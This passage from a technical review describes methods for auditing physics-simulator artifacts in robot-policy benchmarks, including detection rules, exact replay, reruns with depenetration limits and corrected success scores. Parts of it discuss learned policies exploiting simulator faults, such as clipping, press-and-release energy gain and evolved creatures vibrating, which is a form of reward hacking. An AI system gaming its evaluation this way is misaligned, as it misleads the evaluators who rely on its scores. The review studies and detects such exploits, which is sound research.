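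An open gripper gives a cleaner test, because it should hold nothing. For RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues flag an episode if an opened gripper keeps carrying an object. To count, only the fingers can be touching or supporting the object half a second after the gripper opens, and the object must move at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In one flagged episode, a power drill hangs from a single finger past the edge of the table. In another, a plate rises 10 cm with a finger that touches it on only one side.

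Of 20 flagged clips checked by eye, ten showed an object that stuck to the gripper or passed through it. The other ten were normal, and in five of those the robot was packing cans or boxes into a bin. A real hand can also carry things without squeezing, as when a finger hooks a mug by its handle or a palm supports a bowl from below. In those cases the upward force acts on surfaces the hand can reach without passing through the object.

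Sticking mostly hurt the policies' performance. Only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes (about 3%) succeeded, compared with 18% of all RoboLab episodes. Sticking doesn't help a policy put an object down, because the object won't leave the gripper.

Overlap can also help a policy by letting an object pass through the hand that is holding it. *Learning Dexterous Object Handover* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to pass objects between two multi-fingered hands in simulation. According to Abuelsamen, only the receiving hand learns, while the giving hand holds the object without moving for the whole episode, so the receiver has to take the object from a hand that never opens. The paper labels episodes in which the object clipped through the giver's hand "Indetermination" and counts them toward its 94% success rate, measured over 100 episodes with a short prism.

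In this case, clipping raised a learned policy's score. To tell whether the policy learned to cause the clipping, we would have to compare how often it happened early and late in training. A force threshold could miss an episode like this, but the crossing check for thin walls would find it.

### Pressing and releasing to gain motion

A policy might also get more energy out of overlap than it put in. Suppose an arm presses a light block into a table at 0.05 m/s for 100 ms, and the block sinks 5 mm because the solver handles the unequal masses poorly. When the arm lifts, an engine that removes the overlap in one 4 ms step can give the block a speed of up to 1.25 m/s, or 25 times the pressing speed. A policy that repeats this could make an object hop toward a goal or a robot hop across the floor.

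Not every contact model lets bodies gain energy from overlap. A spring-and-damper model like Drake's pushes harder while bodies approach than while they separate, so each contact cycle should lose energy. In PhysX, the overlap may need to be deep before bodies gain energy, since the can in RoboTwin hardly moved when released from 10 mm inside the basket floor.

To test for it, the auditor can split the log into cycles that begin and end with the bodies apart. For each cycle, the work that the robot did on the object is

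W = Σ J_robot · v_robot,

where v_robot is the velocity of the robot's surface at the contact. The energy that the object gained is

ΔE = ½m(v_end² − v_start²) + mgΔh,

plus any change in its energy of rotation. If ΔE exceeds W in cycle after cycle, and no other moving body touches the object, the contacts are supplying energy. It matters that v_robot belongs to the robot and not to the object. A finger at rest does no work, however hard the engine pushes the object off it.

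Repeated contact is often a normal part of a task. Abuelsamen describes in-hand rotation as a task in which contacts break and re-form while the object stays held, so a good policy would show many contact cycles. A robot can also nudge a block into place with a series of taps. In both cases the object gains energy while the finger advances, and W accounts for that gain.

The evolved creatures that vibrated across the ground are the classic example of this pattern. They triggered long time steps, which would have deepened each overlap because a body moves farther in a longer step. Selection for distance travelled then favoured the vibration because the corrections supplied the energy for the movement.

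### Overlap that recurs, grows with training and tracks reward

The patterns above describe single events. If the policy has learned to produce overlap, the overlap will recur at the same stage of the task across many rollouts, increase at later checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), and coincide with higher reward. The auditor needs all three signs because each one alone often has an innocent cause.

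*Recurrence.* Lining up rollouts by events such as first touch, lift and release shows whether deep overlap keeps appearing at the same stage. When it does, the scene is often responsible. On five RoboTwin tasks that place objects in thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations produce the same ejections without any learning, so these ejections need not be a habit of the policy. There is more reason to suspect the policy when the overlap doesn't appear in a script or in other policies.

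*Growth over training.* An untrained policy rarely reaches the object, so average depth tends to rise during training just because the policy makes contact more often. If an early checkpoint makes contact in 10% of episodes and a late one in 90%, and each contact is 1 mm deep, the average over all episodes rises from 0.1 to 0.9 mm even though the contacts are no deeper. The auditor should therefore compare depth only among episodes with contact, and at similar grip force, since a firmer grip also increases depth in a compliant engine. Tang and colleagues report success rates at different depth limits for finished policies, so their results can't show whether overlap grew as the policies learned.

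*Link to reward.* Within one checkpoint, the auditor can compare episodes with and without deep overlap:

D = P(success | deep) − P(success | shallow).

An exploit should give a positive D. In the audits by Zhou and colleagues, which flag thrown objects rather than deep penetration, the same difference was negative. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 of 59 episodes with an artifact and in 197 of 201 without one. In RoboLab, π0.5 succeeded in 21.0% of flagged episodes and 29.9% of the rest.

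D can also be positive for a good policy. A peg touches the walls on all sides when it enters its hole but only the rim when it misses, so overlap and success rise together. Comparing episodes up to the same stage, such as when the peg is halfway in, removes much of this effect. Scene difficulty can also distort D in either direction if some starting positions cause both overlap and failure.

### Which patterns have helped a policy

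| Pattern | Seen to help | Seen to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden depth, fast exit, unexplained momentum | By luck, when a thrown can landed back in its basket | RoboTwin's containers; every RoboDojo and RoboCasa artifact in XR-1's episodes |
| Overlap that holds an object | Fixed-pose baselines, which had no training | Objects stuck to RoboLab's open grippers |
| Object that passes through a hand | The handover policy's success rate | Some of RoboLab's flagged grippers |
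| Press and release | Evolved creatures | No example above |
| Overlap that grows with training and reward | No example above | Does not apply |

The help in the first row is accidental. The engine throws the can in an uncontrolled direction, so a policy can't easily learn to use it. Zhou and colleagues tested a policy called XR-1 on two benchmarks. It had an artifact in 7 of 40 RoboDojo episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes, and all 12 failed. One of the two LIBERO episodes with an artifact succeeded. In that episode, a finger touched a ketchup bottle again during the release, and the bottle's speed jumped from 0.25 to 0.62 m/s for one step. This small disturbance came at the end of a placement and probably did not affect the outcome.

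False holding and clipping are more useful to a learner because they last longer and repeat more reliably. The evidence for these two patterns is also the weakest. The tangled grasps come from untrained baselines, and the handover paper shows that clipping had a benefit but not that the policy learned to exploit it.

There is better evidence that agents in general learn to exploit simulators. Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, in which teams of simulated agents competed, as an example of reinforcement learning agents exploiting simulator bugs during training. The assembly result in *A Balanced Data Diet* comes closer to showing trained robot policies exploiting overlap, but the "contact dynamics" those policies exploited also include friction and other effects.

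Few overlap exploits have been confirmed, perhaps because of which policies people have checked. The policies in the SimuGuard audits are mostly vision-language-action models, which Abuelsamen describes as fitted directly to human demonstrations. Such a policy gets no reward from the simulator, so it has little opportunity to learn the simulator's faults. Reinforcement learning gives a policy much more opportunity to learn them. Sixty of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey learn from a reward, most of them in GPU simulators, and none of the 113 measured penetration in the physics its policy ran in.

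## Testing whether the outcome depends on the overlap

An auditor can tell from patterns in a log that overlap pushed or held an object, but not whether the episode would have ended differently without it. To find out, the auditor reruns the episode in simulation with the recorded motor commands, changing only how the engine removes overlap. If the success check gives the opposite result, the outcome depended on that removal. The comparison is fair only if everything else is the same in both runs, which takes some care to ensure once bodies touch.

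### Exact replay

Before changing anything, the auditor needs a replay that reproduces the recording. Small errors grow quickly when objects collide. If a difference of a trillionth of a metre doubled every 20 ms, it would reach a millimetre in 0.6 s. A millimetre may determine whether a can catches the rim of a basket, so an inexact replay could change the outcome even if the auditor changed nothing.

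SimuGuard rebuilds the scene in a new process and applies every recorded command from the first physics step. Resuming from a state saved just before the suspicious contact would be quicker, but in PhysX this stops working once bodies touch, because the engine keeps internal contact data from one step to the next. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, users can't save and restore these data, and have to restart from the beginning to get the same result. Zhou and colleagues found that runs resumed during contact ended up millimetres to centimetres apart in SAPIEN, and 0.2 to 1 mm apart after 500 steps in Isaac Sim.

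MuJoCo lets users save everything that affects the next step, which includes more than positions and velocities. Its solver starts each step from the previous step's accelerations, which is called a warm start. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, a different warm start has a negligible effect on the physics, but the tiny differences can grow exponentially. LIBERO's code also overwrites the warm start before each step. When Zhou and colleagues restored the recorded warm starts, all 400 LIBERO episodes replayed exactly, but none of the 33 they tried without restoring them did.

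Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes two kinds of save in Genesis. A snapshot holds little more than positions, velocities and accelerations. An auditor needs the other kind, a checkpoint, which also holds the contacts, the solver's last solution and its warm start, so a restored run continues bit for bit.

Some outcomes depend on values outside the physics state. RoboTwin's success checks, for example, use the gripper opening that the policy commanded. In a task where the robot stacks three bowls, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the outcome of all 12 failures when they restored that value, but of only 7 when they didn't.

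ManiSkill's *Replaying/Converting Trajectories* describes an option that replays stored states instead of actions, which guarantees that every step matches the original. This option is no use for this test because it puts each object where the recording had it, so changing an engine setting could never alter the result.

Hardware and threading can also make a replay diverge from the original run. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, identical results require the same hardware and simulator version, and changing a parameter during a GPU simulation can by itself make two runs diverge. An auditor can test for this by setting the parameter to the value it already has. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum reports in *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap* that PhysX runs differed when bodies overlapped in the first frame,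 even with the engine's enhanced determinism option on. Scenes that start in overlap therefore need particular care.

Exact replay is still possible. Zhou and colleagues replayed 96 failed RoboTwin episodes, 110 RoboLab episodes and 13 RoboDojo episodes, and matched every recorded value. Twenty-five RoboTwin replays on a different machine also matched.

### Which setting to change, and for how long

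In PhysX, the natural setting to change is the depenetration limit, because lowering it slows the removal of overlap without changing the commands, masses or shapes. The timing of the change matters as much as the choice of setting. On RoboTwin's can task, 2 of LingBot-VA's 23 failed episodes contained no artifact, yet both succeeded when Zhou and colleagues applied a 1 m/s limit from the first physics step. Both also succeeded with a heavier can. A change that early alters the grasp and everything after it, so a different outcome doesn't show whether the artifact caused the failure.

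They therefore switched the limit on 0.1 s before the first artifact and checked that everything up to that moment matched the recording. The remaining choices are which bodies to limit and when to stop. The table gives their results for LingBot-VA on five RoboTwin tasks that involve placing or stacking objects in baskets and bowls. On these tasks, 40 of the policy's failures and 19 of its successes had an artifact, and its reported success rate was 83.1%.

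| Limit of 1 m/s applied to | Failures that pass | Successes that fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every body, until the episode ends | 32 of 40 | 9 of 19 | 91.9% |
| The thrown object, until 0.2 s after the artifact begins | 21 of 40 | 10 of 19 | 87.3% |
| The thrown object and the body it touched, for the same time | 23 of 40 | 10 of 19 | 88.1% |
| The thrown object, until its overlap has cleared | 19 of 40 | 11 of 19 | 86.2% |

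The limit on every body turns more failures into successes, probably in part because one episode can contain several ejections. The 37 can episodes with an artifact contained 152 ejections, and a limit that lasts 0.3 s can't stop later ones. But a limit that stays on also affects ordinary contacts for the rest of the episode, so a changed outcome may not be due to the artifact under test. The brief limit on one object gives clearer evidence, and Zhou and colleagues used it for their scores.

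The control applied the brief limits to 133 episodes without an artifact, starting when the gripper first touched an object. No outcome changed, as expected if the limit is harmless in normal contact, because a 1 m/s limit has no effect in a 4 ms step until the overlap exceeds 4 mm. The control is less informative about failures because only ten of the episodes failed.

The test also can't show how sensitive an ejection is to small changes. When Zhou and colleagues raised the number of solver iterations instead of limiting the separation speed, the can still reached a median peak speed of 11.2 m/s. Yet 12 of the 21 can failures became successes, compared with 18 under the limit on every body. Any small disturbance may prevent the false contact or make the can land back in the basket. A single flipped outcome is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the auditor should repeat the test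 with several limits. LingBot-VA's corrected success rate was 87.7, 87.3 and 86.2% with brief limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s, respectively, on the thrown object, so at least the overall rate is stable.

The same test showed that the artifact also affects RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations. RoboTwin scores a policy on a seed only if the scripted demonstration succeeds on that seed first. On the can task, it skipped 22 seeds because the demonstration failed. Sixteen of those demonstrations contained an artifact, and 13 of the 16 succeeded with the limit on, so the simulator's error had changed which scenes entered the benchmark.

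### Successes that turn into failures

An audit that examines only failures will miss overlap exploits, because they are recorded as successes. The episodes that most need review are those that passed as recorded but fail when the engine removes overlap more slowly. Among successes with an artifact, these made up 10 of 19 for LingBot-VA and 3 of 4 for HyVLA, a vision-language-action model that Zhou and colleagues tested on the same five tasks.

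These flips show that the recorded success depended on the contact response, but not that the policy had learned to use it. Eight of LingBot-VA's ten flips came from the can task, where a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket by luck. The limit doesn't remove the false contact, so the can still gets a push of around 1 m/s, which may carry it over the rim instead of high into the air and back into the basket. Some of these placements might have succeeded without any push.

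New rollouts can show whether a policy learned to exploit the fault or benefited from it by chance. A policy that relied on the fault should do worse once the fault is gone. In a repaired version of the engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 20 of 20 new episodes on the can task, compared with 15 of 20 in the released version. So LingBot-VA didn't need the fault, and the flipped successes were most likely accidents.

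Lowering the depenetration limit is the wrong test for false holding. If a mug is held up by fingers that have sunk into its wall, a lower limit slows their separation, so the mug stays up. Success under a lower limit is therefore no evidence of a sound grip.

A better change would be to briefly switch off only the contacts on parts of the hand that lie inside the object's detailed mesh. If the mug then falls while the fingertips are still pressing on it, the overlap was holding it up. The auditor would need to run the same test on a sound grasp as a control. Zhou and colleagues report no such rerun for the objects that stuck to RoboLab's open grippers, and they have not fixed the cause. Their flipped outcomes all come from RoboTwin, which runs on PhysX. In MuJoCo the corresponding setting is the contact time constant, but lengthening it also softens every affected contact, including the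 grip.

### Bounds and four scores

Once the auditor knows which episodes contain an artifact, there are several ways to correct the success rate. Let N be the number of episodes, S the number of successes, A the number of episodes with an artifact and S_A the number of successes among those. If only the episodes with an artifact could have ended differently, the true rate lies between

(S − S_A) / N and (S − S_A + A) / N.

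At the lower bound all of these episodes fail, and at the upper bound they all succeed. To get a single figure, Zhou and colleagues compare four scores. The replay score replaces each recorded outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure) with the outcome r of the rerun:

replay score = (S + Σ(r − y)) / N,

where the sum covers the episodes with an artifact. For LingBot-VA on the five tasks, N = 260, S = 216, A = 59 and S_A = 19. Its bounds are 197/260 and 256/260, or 75.8 and 98.5%. The new rollouts in the last row have their own count of successes, S′, and episodes, N′.

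| Score | Formula | LingBot-VA | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | S / N | 216/260 = 83.1% | The policy is responsible for every recorded outcome |
| Replay | (S + Σ(r − y)) / N | (216 + 21 − 10)/260 = 87.3% | The policy would still have chosen the recorded actions |
| Exclusion | (S − S_A) / (N − A) | 197/201 = 98.0% | Episodes with an artifact are as hard as the others |
| New rollouts with the limit on | S′ / N′ | 148/170 = 87.1% | The limit changes nothing else that matters to the task |

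HyVLA's four scores are 90.0, 91.0, 95.6 and 78.4%. It beats LingBot-VA on the reported and replay scores and loses on the other two, so a paper that publishes one corrected score without naming the correction method could support either ranking.

The bounds don't account for artifacts the detector missed. Zhou and colleagues checked for these by replaying all 260 episodes in the repaired engine. Three of the four unflagged failures passed on replay, so missed artifacts probably caused at most three of the failures.

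### Why a permanent limit misleads

Leaving the depenetration limit on for whole rollouts works as a fix on some tasks but lowers success rates on others. LingBot-VA's successes on the can task rose from 67 to 81 of 90, and it stacked two or three bowls in every episode. But its success rate fell from 90% to 50% on Place Object Basket, where only 2 of the 20 original episodes had an artifact. HyVLA's fell from 95% to 45.5% on the same task, and from 100% to 70% when placing bread in a basket.

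Zhou and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. One plausible reason is that the limit also slows the correction in the grip, so an object may sit deeper between the fingers or come free later than it did in training. Whatever the reason, the policy is now doing a different task from the one it trained on.

Other permanent changes have the same problem, even when they raise the score. Increasing the can's mass from 10 g to 100 g raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 74.4% to 95.6%. This increase doesn't show what share of failures the artifact caused, because a heavier can is also harder to knock over or drag with a finger.

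### Results in a repaired engine

Repairing the fault avoids most of these assumptions. Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to one constant in PhysX's collision detection, changed it in RoboTwin's copy of the engine, and ran new episodes. On the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, it succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with the repair and 721 without it, so the repair did not make the benchmark easier in general.

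The evidence from those 200 episodes is weaker than the totals suggest. Of the 83 seeds the two engines shared, LingBot-VA succeeded on 8 only in the repaired engine and on 2 only in the released one. If the engine made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, by an exact test. The evidence from HyVLA is stronger because Zhou and colleagues ran it for 300 episodes in each engine. Its successes rose from 269 in the released engine to 290 in the repaired one, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1.

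These results also provide a check on the four scores. For LingBot-VA, exclusion gave 98.0% and the repaired engine gave 98%. For HyVLA, they gave 95.6% and 96.7%. The replay scores were much lower, at 87.3% and 91.0%. The replay score, which Zhou and colleagues use as their main estimate, therefore seems too low on these tasks, probably because the limit slows the false push instead of preventing it.

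Exclusion did well because most ejections came after a good placement. In the can-task clips that the five engineers reviewed, the robot was on track before 38 of 40 ejections. Exclusion would do worse where clumsy handling causes the artifact, since it would remove the policy's worst episodes. It would also mislead if a policy used overlap to get through the hardest scenes, because only the easy scenes would remain.

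For evaluators who can't patch the engine, two settings achieved much of the same effect in RoboTwin. Reducing the contact offset of the objects and containers from 10 mm to 1 mm gave LingBot-VA 95 successes in 100 episodes, with an artifact in 6. Switching off the persistent contact manifold, a PhysX feature that reuses contact data between steps, gave 97 successes, with an artifact in 3.

The repair also changed how the policies ranked. Zhou and colleagues ran five policies on the container tasks in both engines. They then trained each policy on real demonstrations and tested it on a two-armed robot, which had to stack bowls, stack blocks and place objects in a basket.

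| Policy | Robot successes in 30 trials | Success rate, repaired engine | Success rate, released engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 98% | 89% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 98% | 86% |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 95% | 82% |
| HyVLA | 20 | 94% | 90% |
| StarVLA | 10 | 71% | 60% |

HyVLA ranks first in the released engine but fourth on the robot. After the repair, the rank correlation with the real results rises from 0.40 to 0.97, which is encouraging, though the top four policies are very close. Counting all 300 of HyVLA's episodes gives it a success rate of 96.7% in the repaired engine, which would put it above LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87. On the robot, the two differ by only one success in 30.

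A correction doesn't always change rankings. Zhou and colleagues compared eight models' scores on RoboDojo with published results from real robots. Removing the artifacts did not change the order of any pair of models, and the correlation stayed at 0.81. Only 10 of the 416 flagged episodes were successes, and most of the models were failing for other reasons.

### The objection that the policy would have acted differently

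A policy chooses actions based on what its cameras show. If the can stays in the basket during the rerun, the policy would see a different scene and might choose different actions, but the rerun still uses the commands recorded after the can flew away in the original run. By this argument, the replay score measures an episode that would not have happened with the policy in control.

The objection matters little for actions before the artifact, because the scene the policy is responding to is the same in both runs until then. It also matters little if the robot has already let go and only has to withdraw. It matters much more in a task with several stages. After a bowl flies off, the policy may reach for it or continue stacking in the wrong place, and those movements could knock over a stack that had stayed up in the rerun. Only 2 of the 12 failed episodes in the three-bowl task passed when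 rerun with the brief limit, and mismatched actions may be part of the reason. A failure that persists in the rerun is therefore not always the policy's fault.

Zhou and colleagues replayed each of the 21 can failures up to 1 s before the artifact, then let the policy, LingBot-VA, choose new actions. The policy succeeded in 10 of the 21 cases with unchanged physics and in 15 with a clamp that kept the can's speed below 2 m/s. Seven cases succeeded only with the clamp and two only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

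LingBot-VA samples its actions at random, so it often avoids the ejection on a second attempt even when the engine is unchanged. One takeover per episode can't distinguish this from the effect of the clamp, but comparing success rates over several takeovers with each version of the engine could. Replaying the recorded actions tests only whether this particular execution would have passed if the engine had removed the overlap more gently.

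New rollouts in a repaired engine also answer the objection, but only for the overall success rate. They can't show whether an individual episode's outcome depended on the overlap, because the repair also affects ordinary contacts during the grasp. When Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the repaired engine, 27 of the 197 episodes that had previously succeeded without an artifact failed.

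### From flag to verdict

The following procedure combines these tests. Its first steps follow SimuGuard's method, but no one has yet tested the whole sequence.

1. *Review the flag.* Watch the motion and compare the depth with how far the bodies moved. If gravity or the robot explains the event, the recorded outcome stands.
2. *Replay the episode unchanged.* If the replay leaves the recording before the artifact and the auditor can't find out why, the verdict is "undetermined". This happened with three RoboTwin episodes on a cabinet task, and Zhou and colleagues left them out of their counts.
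3. *Choose a change that suits the artifact.* For a thrown object, limit that object's depenetration speed from 0.1 s before the artifact to 0.2 s after it. For an object that seems to hang on overlap, switch off the contacts inside it.
4. *Repeat the rerun at several strengths,* such as limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s. Confirm that the log matches up to the switch and that the artifact disappears or weakens afterwards.
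5. *Run a control.* Apply the same change to similar episodes without an artifact. If their outcomes change too, the test is too disruptive to use.
6. *Compare the outcomes* using the table below.

| Recorded outcome | Outcome of the reruns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | All succeed | The failure depended on the artifact |
| Failure | All fail, with the artifact gone | The failure stands, unless later actions were a reaction to the artifact |
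| Success | All succeed, with the artifact gone | The success stands |
| Success | All fail | The success depended on the artifact, a possible exploit |
| Either | Mixed, or the artifact remains as strong | Undetermined |

Before attributing a possible exploit to the policy, the auditor should confirm that the overlap recurs across rollouts and grows with training, and that the policy's success rate falls in new rollouts once the fault is removed. Without this evidence, the verdict should remain that the success depended on an artifact.

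Auditors will often have to label an episode's outcome "undetermined". For LingBot-VA, the brief limit on one object and the lasting limit on every body give different outcomes in at least 12 of the 59 episodes with an artifact. An auditor who required the two limits to agree would label those 12 undetermined. The corrected success rate is 87.3% if they are counted as failures and 91.9% if they are counted as successes. Publishing that range with the number of undetermined episodes is more accurate than reporting a single rate based on one of the limits.
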